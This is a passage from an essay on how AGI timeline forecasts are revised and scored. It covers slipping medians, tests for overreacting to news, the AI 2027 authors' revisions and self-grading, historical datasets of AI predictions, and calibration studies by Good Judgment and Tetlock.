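A forecaster who updates correctly will move his date somewhat later as time passes without the event, though people often treat a date that keeps moving later as a sign of bad forecasting. If nothing has happened by year 5, B must discard the 24% of his probability that lay on earlier dates and scale up the other 76% to make 100%. His median then moves 3.6 years later, to year 13.6, because half of that 76% lies beyond that date. This happens even if he has not changed his mind about anything.

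| Nothing has happened by | A's median | B's median |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Year 5 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Year 7 | 7.3 | 16.0 |

B could have predicted this. At the start he gave a 76% chance that the event would not happen by year 5. If he expected no other news, that was also the chance that he would be naming a later date by then.

How fast the median slips depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next short period if it hasn't happened already. While nothing happens, the median slips at a rate equal to today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median date. If the hazard never changes, the median slips by one year every year. Someone who always gives the event a 6.7% chance in the coming year can therefore say "ten years away" for decades without contradicting herself. Her original forecast's score still falls as time passes without the event.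 After 30 years, the forecast will have given this outcome only a one-in-eight chance, for a score of −2.1, and a rival who gave it better odds will have a higher score.

Waiting can also make a forecaster less sure of the date. B's 80% interval ran from 2.8 to 36 years at the start. After five years without the event, it runs from 6.3 to 42 years, about three years wider. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expects its uncertainty to fall on average as data comes in, but that it could rise if AI seems further away, because the probability would then spread over more late years.

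Waiting alone can't make a forecaster's median date earlier. If she names an earlier date than before, she must have learned something, changed her method or changed what she is forecasting.

### How far a probability should move

Forecasters can also overreact to news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that uses only a person's successive probabilities for one event. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

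The proof is short. Let p be her probability today and q her probability tomorrow. On average she must expect q to equal p, since otherwise she should change p now. It follows that

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

The left-hand sides are the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty, so they are equal.

A belief that starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Once the forecaster learns the answer, her uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement of her belief is 0.21 however the news arrives. In the following example, the news arrives in two steps.

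| Path | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 0% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 30%, 60%, then 100% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 30%, 60%, then 0% | 20% | 0.45 |

The average is 0.21, but no path has that value and one in five has more than twice as much, so a single path is weak evidence. Under Augenblick and Rabin's tighter bound, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5. Exceeding that would take 28 swings of 30 percentage points each.

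Very little movement in a forecaster's probability is even weaker evidence that she is irrational. If her probability that an event will happen by a deadline falls from 30% to zero by one point a month, the squared changes add up to only 0.003. That can still be rational. If her initial 30% was right, there was a 30% chance that the event would happen and her probability would jump to 100%.

Augenblick and Rabin therefore pool many questions and advise using the test only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 14 questions like this one. They applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

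The test works only for the probability of a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's successive estimates of an average value could follow any sequence, because there is no limit to how widely the possible values might be spread. A median date has the same problem. To check whether a forecaster overreacts, a judge needs the forecaster's successive probabilities that one milestone will be reached by one deadline.

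### The Metaculus dates for AGI

The Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to the Forethought essay. Sarma and colleagues report a shift of the same size for both the weaker and the stronger definitions on the site, including criteria that involve robotics. The forecast date moved about 40 years earlier, from about 2070 (50 years after 2020) to about 2030 (5 years after 2025), although the passage of time without AGI would by itself have moved it slightly later.

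Because the questions have written criteria, a change in what people mean by AGI is less likely to explain the shift to earlier dates than it would be if an expert had revised an offhand date. The shift may also partly reflect different people joining the site over the years. The most plausible main cause is still news about AI progress, which was much faster in that period than most forecasters had expected. If forecasters could have predicted that their date would keep moving earlier, they should have moved it earlier at once.

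A censored score would reflect none of this. A lognormal forecast made in 2020 with a median of 50 years and a sigma of 1 gives a 98% chance of no AGI by 2026, so its score is almost perfect, at −0.02. Forecasters abandoned such dates because of evidence about progress towards AGI, which doesn't affect the score.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second date was about six years away, compared with an earlier figure of five years in 2025. This is weak evidence that the forecast has slipped, because the five-year figure is rounded and the dates for the two questions differ by four years. A little slippage would also be expected as time passes without the event. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a sigma of 1, the median date moves about four months later if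 the event does not happen in the first year.

### How the *AI 2027* authors revised their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough dated forecasts for readers to separate some of the causes. The AI Futures Project lists these medians for AI at the level of top human experts:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
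| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a forecast that gives only a year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved 29 months later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved 42 months later. If their April forecasts were lognormal distributions with a sigma of 1, the passage of that time without the event would have moved Kokotajlo's median about four months later and Lifland's about two. It therefore accounts for only a small part of either revision.

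One reason Kokotajlo gave, in November 2025, was that events seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the group's model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down ("downlift"). His November change came from the first results of a new model. Much of Lifland's revision was therefore a change of method, which may have been an improvement but isn't evidence that AI itself had slowed.

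In 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Time passing without the event can't make a forecast earlier, so these shifts must come from new evidence or a changed model.

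The August revision is harder to interpret. Its medians were slightly earlier again, but the *Q2 5 2026 timelines update* also changed the model and clarified the definition. It added two ways of predicting the automated coder, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from AI companies' revenue. It also forecast what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, but the group had not agreed on it.

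Such a clarification can move a forecast date without any news. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030. Her overall probability is 40%. If she switches from reporting 40% to reporting 50%, she seems to have become ten percentage points more confident.

News clearly drove the next change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human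 researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The size of that revision depends on a single uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

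The movement test can't establish that Kokotajlo overreacted in moving his dates from 2027 to 2030 and then part of the way back. Until January 2025 he gave about a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and a year later he gave about 10%. The movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.16, but they are always equal for a step that starts at 50%. If he then returned to 50% for the same milestone and deadline, his total movement would be 0.32 with no net fall in uncertainty. That total would still be well below 2.69, the bound for a belief that starts at 50%. His latest forecast also doesn't belong in the same sequence, because it concerns a different milestone, AI researchers.

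Some of these forecasts will soon be easier to judge. In February 2024 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI within about three years. If AGI hasn't arrived by February 2027, he will score −0.7 and a rival who said 10% will score −0.1, and the evidence will favour the rival by 1.8 to 1. A forecast by Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the 2026 updates, offers a clearer test. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% because he thought the model was too confident. If there is no automated coder by then, and no deliberate slowdown, he will score −0.9 and the model −1.2. If the automated coder arrives in time, the model will score better than he does, −0.4 against −0.5.

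## How dated predictions have fared

The *AI 2027* forecasts are too recent to score fully, but people have named dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to pass his test about 30% of the time by 2000. Older forecasts about other technologies can also be checked, and several people have recently begun to grade newer predictions about AI.

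### Turning statements into dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. These came from a set of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about only partial AI or about AI far beyond human ability, since the two kinds were about equally common.

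Armstrong had to decide which date to assign to phrases such as "within thirty years". If someone said this in 2000, he could treat it as a deadline, which gives 2030, or as a range, which has its midpoint in 2015.

The resulting dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Yet 34 of the 95 dates (36%) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala thought the data gave only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. One popular explanation for such a preference is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until late in their career. A count of dates can't establish motives, however. People also like round numbers, and twenty is in the middle of that range.

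Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Most dated from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field fell. The time between making a prediction and its predicted date had much the same distribution for the failed predictions as for the rest. Armstrong and Sotala therefore suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors.

If people predict every year that AI will arrive in twenty years, almost all of them will be wrong, but those who say it twenty years before AI arrives will be right. The record in 2012 would have contained the same failures whether AI was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2130, so the pattern alone doesn't show when AI will arrive. It is better evidence that many people chose their dates without much regard to how far the technology had come.

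### A misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the dates predicted by 62 experts looked almost identical to those predicted by 33 non-experts. This suggested that working in the field did not help people predict when AI would arrive. AI Impacts later found that the comparison was based on a mistake, and both authors agree.

The public spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but one of the eight columns recording how each person had reached a prediction was labelled "expert authority". That column had marks for exactly 62 predictions and none for the other 33, so AI Impacts inferred that Armstrong and Sotala had read it as a list of experts. The label actually seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An expert who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert.

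The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each counted as an expert for one prediction and as a non-expert for another. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general intelligence, was among the non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless quoted the original finding in their 2026 RAND report, in a passage on how hard it is to check AGI forecasts. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting and researchers checked the facts. Even without the mistake, the finding would have been weak support, because two groups can name similar dates and both be right.

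### Who names early dates

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions. The organisation removed survey results, duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions. Armstrong's rule for dating statements could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same. AI Impacts instead recorded the year from which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This method has the opposite fault, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. The median date was 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 by AI Impacts' method.

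AI Impacts then sorted people by field. The table combines AI Impacts' median dates with percentages that Armstrong calculated for the same groups after the correction.

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted a wait of over 75 years | Median date, statements since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
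| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The last column covers only 41 people, including six futurists and six "others", so the medians for those two groups are very rough. Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the "others".

AGI researchers, who work directly on general-purpose AI, named dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. They have the most relevant knowledge, but AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect them to be too optimistic. People who expect early success are more likely to enter the field, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The data don't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from optimism.

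People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar groups. In four cases it could compare single median dates. The survey date was 11, 7 and 23 years later in three of them and 2 years earlier in the fourth, or about ten years later on average. In the other three cases, the survey date fell within the range of dates in similar people's statements.

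The real gap may be larger, because someone who says publicly that AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely much sooner, whereas surveys often ask for the date by which it is 50% likely. People with surprising views also have more reason to publish them, so dates collected from essays and interviews are probably earlier than the field's typical opinion.

According to one theory, people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 (22%) placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

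AI Impacts tested the law by measuring the correlation between people's ages and how long they predicted AI would take to arrive. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost zero. A few predictions centuries ahead can distort a correlation, but they don't distort Armstrong and Sotala's count, which doesn't support the law either.

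The earliest predictions look optimistic. All six from before 1980 in the cleaned data gave a wait shorter than the whole set's median of 30 years. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been only 1.6%, or (½)⁶.

The people whose early predictions are now famous were apparently more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 people in AI and computer science when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median answer was therefore 50 years away, longer than in the surveys from 2005 to 2013 that AI Impacts collected, in which most medians were between about 20 and 45 years away.

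Michie's respondents were more cautious, but most of their predictions were probably still too early. Researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave HLMI, a more demanding milestone, a 50% chance of arriving only by 2042. The most accurate respondents in 1972 were those who expected a wait of more than 50 years, but the survey results don't show how much longer they expected.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

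In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight people with experience in science and industry independently rate each prediction from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for a prediction that left them wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

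The panel gave its best ratings to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. It gave its worst to the predictions of human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for tasks such as mining.

Albright's threshold was stricter than it sounds. A rating of 2 meant that a good prediction had come true, and 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet. If seven panelists gave a 2 and one gave a 3, the average was 2.125 and the prediction failed, though it would have passed by majority vote. The panelists differed greatly in how many predictions they thought had come true, and they disagreed most about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

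Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, compared this result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their predictions. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely to happen before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the predictions to come true, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them were likely.

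The book's second list contained 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or between 17% (odds of 1 to 5) and 83% (odds of 5 to 1). If every item on the first list was more likely than that, they must have given each one more than 83%. They should then have expected at least 83 successes, compared with about 45. Even if Albright's threshold excluded many successes, they were probably far too confident, although the 100 predictions weren't independent tests.

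Muehlhauser noted that nobody knows how hard these predictions were. No one asked other experts in 1967 for their probabilities, so a 45% success rate could reflect bold predictions or poor judgement. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their list of 100 is hard to read any other way.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser later looked for larger evaluations of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and reported the results for Open Philanthropy in 2019. He found a few, including Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018), but concluded that they all had serious limitations. He then commissioned a new study from the team behind the 2013 work, which had used unusually transparent methods, but the new study's results were also hard to learn from.

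Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this right or wrong, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check.

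Even precise forecasts can be hard to check against a reliable figure. In 1967 a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Researchers checking the prediction found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. A high success rate means little if the predictions were easy. Extending the existing trend, for example, would give a simple standard for comparison, but few of the old studies allow that comparison. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their version of that test convincing.

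Other problems limit what anyone could learn from a good result. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because no one had planned to check their work. Few studies were designed to show why one method did better than another. Today's forecasters may also use different methods and ask different questions from earlier ones, as Muehlhauser thought his own organisation did. A single success rate for "technology forecasts" would therefore be misleading. The records are more useful for showing what a forecaster should write down at the start, including a probability, a deadline and a source that will settle the question.

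### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions for 2025, and two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded them in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Some of the comparisons needed little judgement. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.

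Other grades depended on the graders' choices. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought a plain average would give computing power too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and got a pace of 58% to 66%. The plain average of the 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

The grade for AI's time horizon on programming tasks depended on which prediction it was based on, because a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve on that graph, but 104% as fast as a central curve from the model the graph was supposed to show.

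The hardest quantity to grade was how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. After the scenario appeared, METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, so Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start, which made it seem that there had been almost no progress compared with the original prediction. The AI Futures Project told a reader that there had been significant progress during the year and that this part of the grading was arguably too harsh.

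The two authors compared the scenario's descriptive predictions with events and judged most of them to be on pace. They agreed that AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and that personal assistants had struggled to attract widespread use. They marked a prediction about companies' written rules for their models as easy because it was already true at publication. They also recorded errors. For example, the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but they put the actual lead among American companies at two months or less.

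The grading of *AI 2027* was a self-assessment, but the predictions and results are in a published spreadsheet that others can check. A bigger limitation is that most of these predictions looked less than a year ahead. The scenario's most important claims concern 2027, when AI automates programming and then research. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, assuming progress stays at that pace throughout.

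In August 2026 the *Q2 5 2026 timelines update* graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the disappointing programming score, and the computing power predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It also began to grade the research speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately. Because the two figures don't measure the same thing, the rise alone can't show how much progress sped up.

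The authors thought the scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives high priority to acquiring computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. The leading American company also protects itself against cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees to a standard that the authors believed no company had met. Their largest numerical error was in a survey measure of how important the public considers AI. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result have an advantage over other forecasters.

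### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo had published a similar story in August 2021. That essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, described each year from 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a reader could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

Someone other than Kokotajlo graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

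| Year described | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions, 19 were fully correct (54%). The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when a forecaster looks further ahead, though each year has few predictions.

Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with the editor Clara Collier. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, credits him with foreseeing that companies would spend over $100 million on training a model by 2023 and that later improvements would come from letting models work for longer before answering. He also predicted an American fight with China over chips, but placed it in 2024 instead of 2022. A grader could count that as a success if only the event mattered, but the date was two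 years off.

Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and he agreed he had overestimated how quickly companies could build new chip factories. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps. He said he had basically got this wrong, but that the propaganda's effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Neither he nor Collier could settle the question, because no one had chosen a way to measure the effect in advance.

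Some of his predictions were too high, but he underestimated chatbot use. The essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the number was already in the billions.

The record is impressive for a story with so many details, but it is poor evidence of how accurate such stories usually are, because people graded this one after noticing how well it matched events. Many forgotten essays from 2021 may have made predictions that turned out wrong. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it had a large audience before most of its predictions could be checked.

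Regular forecasts avoid this problem if their authors commit to grading every edition. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and each edition grades the previous set. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, its authors counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partly correct predictions count as half. But the authors did not attach probabilities to the predictions, so readers cannot tell from the rate whether they were overconfident or how difficult the questions were.

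Recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) discusses predictions its author made in January 2026 for that year. By early March, the one about AI's time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative. The author later decided that the prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed too, but on closer inspection found the result ambiguous.

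### Dates that fall in 2026 and 2027

As of October 2026, the best-known dates from AI companies have not passed. Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, a period with almost 15 months left. Anthropic's own date is early 2027. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

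Some evidence from inside Anthropic points to fast progress. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic employees estimated in surveys that AI's effect on their programming speed rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The group thinks these estimates are probably too high, and Kokotajlo put the speed-up at AI companies at 2 times. Programming is also only a small part of "almost all things".

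Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027 in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A reader graded eight of the essay's claims in mid-2026, in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026). Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that freely available models would fall far behind those of the leading companies, but Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The grader left AGI by 2027 open because AI was already strong at programming but, in the grader's view, had not shown that it could carry out research from start to finish on its own.

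That grader disclosed that AI had probably written more than 30% of the post. The grader also published in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the grading easier to check. Amodei's prediction needs similar rules before anyone can grade it, because a judge who waits until 2028 to define "almost all things" could choose a definition that makes the prediction right or wrong.

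Even with an agreed definition, the event arriving on time would be stronger evidence than its failing to arrive. If Amodei's "most likely" meant a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and a rival forecaster said 6%, an arrival by then would favour Amodei by about 8 to 1, while a miss would favour the rival by only 1.9 to 1.

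## How probability forecasts have fared

Forecasters who state probabilities leave a record of their calibration, unlike most people who have named dates for human-level AI. The largest records come from questions that resolve within months, and there is less evidence about calibration over longer horizons.

### Questions that resolve within a year

Friedman and colleagues used the Good Judgment Project to test how much information is lost when forecasts are rounded. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) used the same tournament to study how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. They analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years.

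Each forecaster divided 100% among the possible answers to a question. Moore and colleagues checked how often the answer given the highest probability was right. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of that answer and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%. Both figures are much smaller than the 9% estimated in an earlier review.

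Calibration was worst at the top of the scale. Answers that people gave a 95% probability were right 90% of the time, but answers they called certain were right only 84% of the time. People claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and about one in six of those was wrong and would have scored minus infinity under the log score. People who were almost certain soon after a question opened did especially badly.

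The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15. They gave some of the individuals and some of the teams an hour of training in probability, which included a warning about overconfidence.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
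| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly made people less confident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. The benefit of one hour of training lasted through about nine months of forecasting afterwards. People's ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with how well they did on it.

These forecasters had advantages that someone forecasting human-level AI lacks. Their questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, they could revise their answers as often as they liked, and a leaderboard showed them their scores. The sponsor tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, because it considered them too easy. The project shows that people can be well calibrated about uncertain political events in the near future, but it provides little evidence about very unlikely events.

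### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, had collected much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

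Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly. They thought it far-fetched to expect anyone to name the American president 25 years ahead, but too easy to predict that Iceland would not build a nuclear bomb. Their lists included countries that had a nuclear weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one, and borders that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine changing.

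The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. For each deadline, the "base rate" forecaster gives every event the same probability, the share of events that happened by then. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
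| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell with distance on both subjects, and faster on borders. But even at 25 years, both groups did better than the base rate.

Specialists beat non-specialists only on nuclear weapons. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% and non-specialists 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%, so the specialists were not simply giving every country a higher probability. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan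 tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes. They gave an average probability of 37% to changes that happened within 25 years, while non-specialists gave 41%. Both groups gave 14% to changes that did not happen. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two subjects differ because the engineering needed for a bomb follows much better-defined principles than the politics of secession. This explanation is plausible, but two subjects are too few to test it.

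The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from telling the countries apart. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty for poor separation of events that happened from events that didn't. The calibration penalty was 0.002 for specialists and 0.003 for the others, while the separation penalty was 0.032 for specialists and 0.054 for the others. On borders, both groups had a calibration penalty of 0.002. Forecasters in both groups were therefore fairly well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, and where specialist knowledge helped, it mainly improved separation.

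That result should be discounted somewhat, because people could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Giving Sweden a zero chance of getting the bomb improves a calibration score without showing much skill. It is also unclear whether a forecaster who answered zero meant one chance in 50 or one in 10,000, a difference that matters a great deal for a catastrophe.

The successes on nuclear weapons also depend on three countries, two of which tested within the same year. Tetlock and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between specialists and others across 126 combinations of country and period. But the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country overlap, and some countries appear in both the 1988 and 1997 lists, so the number of independent tests was much smaller than 126. Tetlock and colleagues call the evidence wobbly because the samples were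 small, the selection of questions was favourable and the period proved placid.

The study also tested whether people's forecasts for different periods were consistent. If a country has a 20% chance of going nuclear in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, in ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, in 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later probabilities by less than this rule implies. Nuclear weapons specialists came closest to it. The risk may not be constant, but someone who assumes it is and doesn't fully compound it will understate the chance of an event over a long period.

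### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group for forecasts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in these subjects. They first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists and everyone could revise their forecasts again. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

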